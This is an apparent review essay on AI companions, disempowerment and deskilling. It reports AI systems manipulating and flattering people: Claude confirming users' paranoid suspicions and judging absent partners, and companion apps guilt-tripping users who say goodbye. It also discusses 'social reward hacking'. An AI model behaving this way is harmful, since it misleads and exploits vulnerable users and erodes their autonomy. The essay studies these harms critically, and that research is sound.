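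Researchers disagree about whether the people with the least human company gain or lose the most from AI companions. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion users had higher well-being, especially if they were very lonely. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. Differences in culture, in the apps or in what people wanted from them might explain the conflict. Sahandi and Banks also list an earlier study whose seven types of companion-chatbot user included the "Fulfilled Dependent". Such a person might report high well-being in any survey until the service closed.

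### Three ways a conversation can disempower someone

Surveys depend on what people remember and choose to report. Conversation records show what the AI wrote, and they can include cases too rare for most experiments to catch. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how often they risked situational disempowerment. The paper uses this term for when a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their values.

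They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort his beliefs by persuading him that the land is worthless scrub when endangered species live there. Even if he knows about the species, it could distort his value judgement by pressuring him to put economic needs first when that doesn't reflect what he cares about. Or he might know the facts and want to save the forest, but be short of time and ask the assistant to write his comment to the planners. If the comment misstates his position, his action no longer fits his values.

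Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone went on to believe, what they truly valued or what they did next, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A doctor also has the potential to disempower a patient, because she controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. Whether she does depends on how she uses that position.

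To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude models read the conversations, rate the risk as none, mild, moderate or severe, and summarise groups of similar cases. Severe risks to beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe risks to value judgements and actions were rarer. An experiment with a thousand conversations would probably contain one severe case or none. But at the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with a severe risk to beliefs.

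The risk was much higher in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. The risk to users' beliefs came most often from flattery and less often from outright fabrication. For example, some users thought that relatives or government agents were following them, and Claude told them their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". It also passed moral judgement on users' partners after hearing only one side of a quarrel, and wrote romantic messages with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them.

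In 0.048 per cent of conversations there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent that the user had acted against their own values. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back to say "it wasn't me". The researchers found no signs that users had adopted Claude's value judgements, but people may take years to notice that they have adopted someone else's values. The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report a regret. The model that rated the conversations could also have counted some true beliefs as distorted, because it read only the user's side of the story. If a woman said that her former husband was following her, the model couldn't check whether he was.

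Among conversations with at least moderate risk, signs of actual harm were more common when users were more attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. This fits the suspicion that attachment makes people easier to influence, but easily influenced people might also become attached more readily.

### Whether the problem grew in 2025

One week of conversations can't show a trend, so Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, most sharply from about June. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise was spread over months rather than a single jump.

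The users may have changed as well as the models. They talked more about the riskiest subjects, though the risk also rose within those subjects. They may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or fewer people may have left ratings to complain about obvious mistakes as the models made fewer of them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the rated ones. The records aren't enough to separate these explanations.

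Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, listed Anthropic, which makes Claude, as their employer. They had access to data that outsiders can't get, so outsiders can't easily check the results. However, the findings don't make the company look good, and the researchers published their rating instructions so that others could apply them to other chatbots. Claude models also rated Claude's own conversations, and a model that tends to flatter people might fail to recognise flattery. The models' ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-level scale, many moderate cases could still be rated severe, or the reverse.

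### Deference, deskilling and disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues distinguish disempowerment from two things easily confused with it. Deference means accepting someone else's judgement in place of one's own. A patient who follows her surgeon's advice defers to him, but she isn't disempowered if she understands the operation and it serves what she cares about. Deskilling means losing an ability because a machine now does the task. A sailor who has forgotten how to steer by the stars is deskilled, but he can still go where he wants with satellite navigation. The man who sends the wrong comment about the forest is disempowered even though he can still write a better one.

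On this view, deskilling disempowers people only if they lose an ability they need in order to see the world accurately, sense what matters to them or act on it. Someone who can no longer judge whether a friend is angry without asking an assistant has lost much more of this kind of ability than someone who has stopped doing long division.

The distinction is useful, but a relationship can avoid disempowering someone and still be unhealthy. The sailor is in trouble if the satellites fail. A woman could also leave every conversation with true beliefs and a clear sense of her values, yet talk to the chatbot so much that she hardly sees her friends. Good conversations for everyone also wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment, in which humanity as a whole loses influence over its institutions.

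Some users had clearly become dependent on Claude. They asked it whether to shower or eat first, said they could not make decisions without it and worried about reaching their message limit. Sharma and colleagues examined 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance and found that in about a quarter of them the users' other sources of support had collapsed. Advising these people to use the chatbot less might be useless unless someone also helped them find other support.

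### Why people approve of risky conversations

For all three kinds of risk, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations where the risk was moderate or severe. Approval was also above average when there were signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief, but well below average when there were signs that someone had made a judgement or taken an action that wasn't true to their values. This is probably because the researchers often identified cases of the second kind from expressions of regret, whereas people who believe something false usually don't know it.

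A company can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but not harm they mistake for help. An assistant trained to win approval might learn to agree with people's suspicions because people reward agreement. Kirk and colleagues had feared this kind of "social reward hacking". In their month-long trial, some people came to want an AI more while liking it less, a change that a rating at the end of a good conversation would miss.

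Sharma and colleagues tested part of this worry. Developers often train a separate preference model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant. The researchers used a Claude model to write 3,600 prompts that might lead an assistant to give disempowering answers, such as a moral verdict the user should have reached alone, and kept the 360 that did so most often in a trial run. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and used a preference model of the kind used for Claude to pick among them. This did not make disempowering answers much more or less common. Training of this kind may not create the problem, but it can't be relied on to remove it. The grader that classified the answers was inconsistent, so it could have hidden a small effect.

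Another explanation is that people want to defer. People have long taken even moral questions to priests, parents and friends. Someone who has spent all day making decisions at work may be glad to let an assistant choose her holiday, and that preference is authentic. If she would still endorse the arrangement after thinking it over, a company that forced her to decide everything herself would be overriding her wishes in the name of her autonomy.

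A user's thumbs up may reflect either a considered choice or momentary relief. It also applies to a whole conversation, so it doesn't show whether she would have preferred an answer that helped her think for herself. Asking her again a month later, once she knows how the advice turned out, would be a better test. Researchers could also randomly assign people to an assistant that gives verdicts or one that asks questions, follow them across many conversations, and interview them about what they believed and did.

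A far more capable assistant would presumably know more about the forest than any planner. That would make honest mistakes less likely, but it wouldn't prevent flattery, because an assistant can know the truth and still tell people what they want to hear. Its greater knowledge might even make people more likely to leave value judgements to it. If the assistant had been right about every fact for ten years, the man might see no reason to decide for himself whether the forest mattered more than the new development.

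## What happens when an AI companion is changed or withdrawn

When a company changes or shuts down a chatbot, it affects all the users at once, regardless of what is happening in their lives. Researchers can treat this as a natural experiment, in which someone outside the study makes the change and they observe what follows. Users' own troubles are therefore less likely to explain the results than in the year-long surveys. But researchers mostly hear from users who post about their loss, and rarely from those who weren't much bothered.

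### Replika's missing feature

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content on it. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed. The company tightened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. About half of its users were in a romantic relationship with their Replika. Companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

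De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and their share of all posts rose by 11 percentage points. That share did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains the reaction.

Posts containing phrases such as "I want to die" rose from 4 to 63, still under 1 per cent of the total, and the forum's moderators put up links to suicide prevention hotlines. Most of the reaction was sadness and anger rather than a mental health crisis, though a few people may have been in real danger.

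Users still had the same app, account and character name, but many felt that their companion was gone. Some called it "lobotomized", according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). De Freitas and colleagues call this identity discontinuity, the sense that a companion is no longer the same individual. They draw on research, inspired by Parfit's thought experiments, that found people are more likely to see someone as a different person after a change in moral character or personality than after a loss of memory. A companion that turns cold may therefore seem more like a stranger than one that loses its memory.

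To find out whether this was grief or annoyance at a worse product, the researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things. On a 100-point scale, users expected to mourn their Replika (64) less than a pet (75) but more than a favourite brand (47). They didn't expect losing it to disappoint them more than losing a favourite app or car, so mourning seems to be separate from disappointment. However, the company's chief executive had helped to post the survey on Replika's forums, where the most devoted users probably gather.

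In an experiment, 320 users of various companion apps imagined an update. Mourning averaged 51 if the update made their companion cold towards them, compared with 8 if nothing changed. An option to go back to the old version reduced the 51 only to 39, so people still minded the change even when they could undo it. Where nothing had changed, the same option raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a change they hadn't noticed.

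### When the companion gets better

A stable relationship with an AI has to survive a change in the AI's power. De Freitas and colleagues studied such a change by asking 302 users to imagine that an update had improved their companion. Mourning averaged 14 with no change and 21 when the companion had become better at understanding their emotions. It rose to 40 when the companion could also talk to thousands more people at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. Participants agreed that this last version was more capable than the old one.

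The scenario comes from the film *Her*, and people may react differently to a real case. But the scenario is a small version of Aristotle's puzzle about wishing that a friend would become a god. A companion on its way to superintelligence would go through many such updates, and each could improve it by any technical measure and still leave its user feeling they had lost someone.

### GPT-4o

On 6–7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. OpenAI called GPT-5 its "most advanced model", but one student told the company's CEO, Sam Altman, that it was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

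*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o from the nine days around the change. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to the model, 13 per cent expressed practical reliance on it, and some expressed both. One user who had treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its sudden removal a huge blow. So people can depend on a model because they have built their work around its habits, even without romance or friendship.

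Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a protest about rights. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The argument is plausible, but Lai tested it by comparing the wording of posts, and complaining that OpenAI took away your choice is already close to complaining about your rights. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag.

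A later study by De Freitas and colleagues compared the two events. Both led to a backlash, De Freitas reports in his review, but Replika users expressed more sadness and were more likely to write as if they had lost their companion entirely. This fits how close people felt beforehand. Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, while ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below every human relationship they were asked about. In both groups, those who described the chatbot as a partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health after the change.

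OpenAI later retired GPT-4o again. The protest had brought the model back for a time, but users had what Pettit calls latitude rather than liberty, because nothing obliged the company to keep the model or to ask them before withdrawing it.

### China's rules on human-like AI

In April 2026 five Chinese state agencies issued rules, effective 15 July, for services that offer sustained emotional interaction by simulating a human personality. Providers may not encourage emotional dependence that damages users' real relationships, and may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. After every two hours of continuous use, they must also remind users how long they have been chatting.

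Around that date, three large companies withdrew custom agents, characters that users had set up themselves, including lovers, pets and dead relatives. Tencent's Yuanbao removed them on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qianwen had done so by 15 July. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, warn that the timing doesn't prove that the rules caused the withdrawals. The ban on virtual partners covers only minors, and several companion apps kept running with new restrictions. ByteDance owns one of these apps, Maoxiang, and recommended it in Doubao's notice for creating new characters. Some users suspected that ByteDance was steering them towards a product that made more money, while others blamed the regulators for giving companies too little time.

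Yuan and colleagues studied 89 posts on the social network RedNote, with over 3,400 comments and replies. Many users had tried to move their companions to another app by copying over chat histories and character descriptions. Some succeeded, and the companion could still pick up details from old conversations. For others, the companion began to mention events that had never happened, or used the same loving words without the warmth. One user compared the move to losing a lover for the second time.

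A chat history is only part of what made the companion familiar. A different model given the same description can produce a different personality, and a new app may not have the same voice or start conversations as the old one did. Some users rebuilt their companions with their own software, but if that software relied on another company's model, that company could withdraw the model too. Running a model at home avoids this, but it takes money and skill, and one user said they didn't own a computer when another suggested it.

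The users also disagreed about how to protest. Some Doubao users wanted to flood Maoxiang with bad reviews to pressure ByteDance, but Maoxiang users objected that they had companions to lose as well. Many people in these discussions accepted that there should be rules, and some said they would have put up with age checks or reasonable fees to keep their companions. As with the Replika posts, the discussions don't show how common these views were among users who didn't post.

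### Saying goodbye

Users sometimes want to end the relationship themselves, and some apps make this harder. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o posed as a user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 1,200 times in all. Five of the six apps used manipulative replies, which followed 37 per cent of the farewells. Some companions tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon. Others offered to show a selfie first, or described grabbing the user's wrist. The researchers had included Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, because they expected it not to manipulate users.

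The pleading came after only four messages, so a long attachment can't explain it. The audit can't show whether the companies designed these replies or training produced them. Either way, a company that earns money from adverts or subscriptions has little reason to remove them.

In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, though presumably from a low base, since most people stop typing at that point. They stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it, especially when the companion sounded needy or controlling, so companies have some reason to avoid crude pleading. But a more capable companion might find ways to keep people talking that they didn't notice or resent, and the risk of losing customers wouldn't deter companies from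 using them.

### Who keeps the memories

Someone who leaves without an argument may still lose a great deal. Suppose a man has confided in the same assistant for six years. He remembers a few dozen of their conversations, while the company can search all of them. In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) call this imbalance memory power asymmetry: one party can record, keep, find and combine the history of a relationship far better than the other. It differs from ordinary secrecy because the man was present for everything in the record.

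Dorri and Zwick describe four ways an assistant's record of its user becomes power over him. The assistant can bring up whichever past episode suits its purpose, such as his regret about last January's spending. If they disagree about what he said, he has only his memory to set against its transcript. He may come to rely on it to know what he promised and what has worked for him before. The record also gradually reveals his fears and weak moments, which the company or a thief could use.

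Leaving then means starting again with a stranger and losing part of his own memory. Like domination, the imbalance exists even if the company never exploits it, and knowing about it may make him more guarded. Friends, by contrast, forget most of each other's embarrassments, which makes it easier for them to forgive and change.

The paper is conceptual and presents no new data. Dorri and Zwick expect a moderate amount of AI memory to help people and a very large amount to harm them, but nobody has shown where the turning point is. The Chinese users' experience supports the claim about what people lose by leaving. These users had valued their companions partly for remembering, which also shows why many people would resist a companion that forgets.

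### Notice, copies and continued access

*“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that no platform has deliberately designed how its companions end. According to a summary on OpenAI's forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, the paper proposes advance notice, a gradual "sunset mode" and chat records that people can read. Companies should also say exactly what is changing and whether it is permanent.

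Notice gives people time to save records and say goodbye. China's rules require notice when a service closes, but set no minimum period. Doubao let users view and save their histories until 15 October, three months after the agents stopped working, while Qianwen told users to save everything before the shutdown. Three months seems a reasonable minimum for something people may have used daily for years. Notice might not make the loss hurt less, though, since sadness in Kirk's trial rose most in the final week.

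The Chinese rules also give users a right to copy their chat histories, but they don't require a format that other apps can read. A common format would make leaving easier and so weaken a company's hold over its users. But it would also give the new company the same record of the man's weak moments, and the old company might keep its copy. Users who can take their records with them therefore also need a right to have the originals deleted. Dorri and Zwick ask for both rights, though neither would bring back the model that gave the companion its manner.

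Replika restored its old version for existing users, and the experiment with the cold companion suggests that continued access of this kind spares people some grief. But the old version may be harmful. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists two dangers that bear on this: a companion can be discontinued, and the relationship has no natural end. A model that agrees with everything a lonely and suspicious man says could do him more damage each year it stays available. Sharma and colleagues' findings on attachment suggest that the users most determined to keep such a model may also be the ones it harms most.

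Repairing the model instead of withdrawing it may still make the companion seem like someone else. An assistant that stops confirming the man's suspicions will probably seem colder to him. Replika's update was partly a safety measure, but many users experienced it as a rejection.

The case for keeping an old model depends on why the company wants to withdraw it. If the company only wants to save money or move everyone to a newer product, it arguably owes attached users a long period of continued access. If the model is encouraging people to harm themselves, the company should change or withdraw it at once and help users who are distressed. Companies would have an incentive to describe every withdrawal as a safety measure, so someone outside the company would need to see the evidence. A regulator could also require companies to promise a minimum lifetime for a companion when they first sell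 it, so that people could decide how much of their lives to build around it before they became attached.

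## Studies of skill and judgement where machines do better

Researchers have studied how much skill pupils, doctors and programmers still have when they lose access to an AI they have worked with, but board games have the longest record. The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at Go, in March 2016. Players of both games have since had years to get used to machines they can't beat.

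### Go after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move with the one KataGo, a superhuman Go program, would have played, using KataGo's estimates of the chance of winning after each. If KataGo's move gave a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's gave 52 per cent, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

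Scores for Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017. Players also tended to depart earlier in the game from sequences found in the records. Before AlphaGo, these new moves scored about 0.6 points lower on average than familiar ones. Estimates imply that the gap then shrank to about 0.1.

Players could have improved by memorising the machine's moves, so Shin and colleagues looked at moves that memorisation couldn't explain. About 60 per cent of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, which come after nearly every game has reached a sequence that nobody has played before. Players also replied better when an opponent departed from the machine's preferred line. They seem to have learned something about how to play, and *Measuring Human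 Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) suggests that seeing an AI's reasoning helps with this kind of learning.

Professionals study with these programs but are not allowed to consult them during a match, so the improvement was in their unaided play, which is the opposite of deskilling. There was no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, so other changes in training may have contributed. But because the improvement followed such a long flat period, its timing makes AI by far the most likely cause.

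Researchers have also tried to teach people what a machine has learned. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that correspond to chess concepts. The researchers kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI and that were new compared with those in human games. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four did better on such positions than before.

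The study taught only four players, and some of their gain could have come from practice with unusual positions. Still, the result suggests that people can learn some superhuman knowledge. But the researchers looked only for fairly simple patterns, and the players were among the best alive. A superintelligence might have ideas that only a few specialists could learn, or that nobody could learn in a lifetime.

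Better play did not make everyone happier. Lee said after his defeat that AlphaGo had made him question human creativity and realise that he had to study Go more. He retired in November 2019, saying that even if he became the best human player, there was an entity that nobody could defeat. Superior machines can therefore take away a person's sense of purpose even in a game, at least if that purpose was to be the best.

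Most chess players were never going to be the best, so they had less to lose when machines overtook humans. Chess.com, the largest chess website, announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022, 25 years after Deep Blue's victory. It has fewer regular players than accounts, and many people joined because of the pandemic or the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. But people clearly still play chess even though machines are better at it.

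### Why human players stopped helping chess programs

For some years after Deep Blue, a person working with a chess program could beat a program working alone. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters also used programs. Programs then calculated short sequences of moves very well but misjudged some long-term plans, so a person who knew their weaknesses could correct them.

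That advantage disappeared as the programs improved, because they left fewer mistakes for a human partner to correct. Suppose a program chooses a bad move in ten positions out of a hundred. Its partner overrules it fifteen times, correcting eight bad moves and spoiling seven good ones. The team makes nine bad moves, one fewer than the program alone. If a better program makes only one bad move in a hundred, the partner can correct at most one, so spoiling just two good moves would make the team worse than the program alone. The partner may play as well as ever, but to find the remaining mistakes he must judge positions better than the machine does.

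A person can still choose the openings or decide how much risk to take. But someone who only wants to win would now do best to accept the program's moves.

### What makes chess and Go favourable

The rules of chess and Go don't change, and every game has a clear result. Right after a game, a player can ask a program where she went wrong and get a reliable answer. But someone who asks an AI whether to leave her job may wait years to find out whether the advice was good, and she will never see how the other choice would have turned out.

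Most players also don't depend on the game for a living. Professionals do, and audiences still pay to watch people play each other. But a translator's clients may not care who translated their contract as long as the translation is right.

Human contests also give players a reason to keep their skills, though organisers have to work to keep computers out. Few other activities give people a similar reason; a hospital, for example, would not stop using a better scanner so that its doctors could compete.

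The balance of power between player and machine is unusual too. Strong chess and Go programs are free, run on a home computer and influence nothing except the game. A player who dislikes one can use another or stop using them. Chess and Go therefore show that people can enjoy and improve at an activity in which machines far surpass them, but they can't show how people would fare if the machine, or its owner, had power over the rest of their lives.

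### Doctors who work with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyse the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of four clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021 but still carried out some colonoscopies without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of unaided examinations in the three months before the change, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after it.

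Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they were not beginners failing to learn. One possible explanation is that doctors look around less when they expect the machine to point things out. In a separate experiment that Zhou mentions, people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the AI was on.

But the study was observational, which Zhou considers its most important limitation. The patients before and after the change may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The second group did include more men, but men are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have raised detection if anything. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. It's also unclear whether patients were chosen at random for unaided examinations after the AI arrived.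 The average number of adenomas per examination fell too, but not by a statistically significant amount. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the finding an early signal, which seems right.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

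| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse after they stopped using it than at the start, once Pedersen and colleagues had adjusted for differences between patients. Six of the 13 doctors had lower rates at the end, five had higher rates and two had about the same.

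Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between aided and unaided examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped using the AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI much, since it didn't improve their results, and so would have had little chance to lose skill. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

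If deskilling is real, it also makes AI look better than it is. In 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without. If using AI had made some of those doctors worse at working without it, part of the difference would come from the skill they had lost. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility, but nobody has shown that it happened.

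### Learning with a machine that knows the answer

Students who rely on AI may never acquire the kind of skill that an experienced doctor could lose. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* with nearly a thousand high school students, who were in Turkey according to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's online magazine. Some students practised mathematics with a chatbot similar to ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a version designed as a tutor, which drew on teachers' advice and gave hints instead of answers. The rest had no chatbot.

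During practice, grades were 48 per cent higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127 per cent higher with the tutor than without either. When the researchers took the chatbots away, students who had used the ordinary one scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had one. Bastani and colleagues think this was because they had used it as a "crutch". Students who had used the tutor largely avoided this harm.

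The students' improvement during practice was therefore a poor guide to what they had learned. A student with the ordinary chatbot would have had good reason to think it was helping, much as people approve of conversations that risk disempowering them. The tutor's result is encouraging because it shows that the harm depends on how the AI behaves. But avoiding harm is a lower standard than leaving students better at mathematics, and the huge gain in practice did not lead to a similar gain afterwards.

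People can also choose to limit the harm themselves. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. When help cost less, people asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse once it was removed. Since people chose whether to ask, some of those who did may have struggled with the puzzles anyway. Still, making help slightly harder to get could help protect learning, like the small obstacles Kirk and colleagues call friction by design.

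Over longer periods, AI's effect on a skill may depend largely on whether people expect to need the skill without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly. But this was not true of users linked to two elite competitions that ban AI, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Among newcomers who reached the ICPC, those whose practice records showed the largest increase in these signs did better when working without AI.

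The researchers think the competitions select people who use AI to practise more effectively and exclude people who let it do the practice for them. People may also practise differently when they expect to compete without AI, as Go professionals presumably do. The records can't separate these explanations, and the pattern is only an indirect sign of AI use.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), a much-discussed study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is weaker evidence. In it, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. When they wrote without ChatGPT in a final session, their results didn't fully recover.

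Only 18 people took part in that session. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate that it needed about 159 participants, and they found that the study's report is inconsistent about which group quoted better in the last session. They add that weaker connections don't necessarily mean people were thinking less. Someone may be unable to quote an essay because ChatGPT wrote it, not because they have lost the ability to write.

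Nobody yet knows whether effects like these add up across a whole society. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why. Experiments can measure whether people learn, but only in small groups. Companies' records cover millions of users, but they show what people do with AI, not what they could do without it. If students stopped learning to write or calculate, those records might show only that the students were getting more done.

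### When people improve on the machine, and when they make it worse

People might not need to match a machine if the two did better together than either did alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

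The effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which was better alone. Adding AI improved people's results by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but adding people lowered the AI's results by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same set of experiments. The AI was equally accurate at both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
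|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who were good at recognising birds could probably tell when the AI had made a mistake. With hotel reviews, people did little better than chance, so they had no good way to decide when to overrule the AI. The human partners of chess programs had the same problem, although the hotel-review AI was far from superhuman.

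The same problem occurs among professionals. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with a chatbot scored 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and doctors without one scored 74, which was not a significant difference. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors gained more from AI in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, where they included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75 per cent of consultations with AI and 65 per cent without.

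Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, reviewed 420 papers on generative AI, which includes chatbots and image generators. Almost none of these papers were in their earlier review. People again did better with AI than without it, and the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. The second result rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. Some of the data may also be wrong, because AI agents did nearly all the work of finding and reading the papers, with only small checks by the researchers. Still, the similarity to the earlier result is striking, given how much the technology has changed.

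Both reviews suggest that people and AI may do better if they divide a task, with each doing the part they are better at. When both make the whole decision and the person then picks an answer, the person has to know when the machine is wrong. Knowing this matters less when the task is divided. But dividing it helps only while people do some parts better, and with a superintelligence there might be few such parts.

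People might also learn when to trust the machine. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers from the first review in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. Only ten of the papers included tests in which people found out the correct answer after each case. With this feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone. Without it, they did slightly worse, though neither result was clear-cut.

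Explanations from the AI seemed to help only when people also got feedback. Without feedback, combinations with AI explanations did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone. Perhaps an explanation that people can't test just makes the AI more convincing. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could be responsible. But the idea fits the Go results, since professionals can check their judgement against a program as often as they like. The Polish doctors still did some unaided examinations, but doctors can't learn from an examination alone which growths they missed.

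If a machine were better at nearly every task with a right answer, these results suggest that people who overruled it would usually make things worse. Companies would then have a good reason to stop them, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. But Vaccaro and colleagues note that there may still be legal, ethical or safety reasons to keep people in charge, or that the AI's aims may not match human values. People who wanted to be able to stop a superintelligence might have to accept some extra mistakes.

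### Which skills people can afford to lose

Losing a skill matters most when people need it to check the machine or to judge what they want for themselves. People can sometimes check a machine's work without the skill it has taken over. If a machine writes a mathematical proof in a language such as Lean, an independent program can verify each step even before anyone fully understands the proof. Doctors have no equivalent program when they examine a bowel for abnormal tissue. Pedersen and colleagues note that in patients with inflammatory bowel disease, this tissue may look different from anything in the AI's training data. If the AI misses it, a doctor will notice only if she can still recognise it herself, so her skill is worth keeping even if the AI does better on average.

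Software may be at a similar stage. Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. Their paper, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, concludes that AI can provide skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves the judging to the developers. But people usually learn to judge code by writing it, so a company that gave all its routine programming to AI might have nobody to replace its good reviewers in twenty years.

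People also need judgement to decide how much to use AI. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) proposes that students could enter a "cognitive debt cycle", in which handing over their thinking gives them less practice at it, so they need the AI more and become less able to tell when they should do without it. The researchers didn't show that this happens, but they found that more senior students and those with more experience of AI were not automatically more careful with it. If the cycle is real, advice to use AI responsibly would come too late for the people who need it most.

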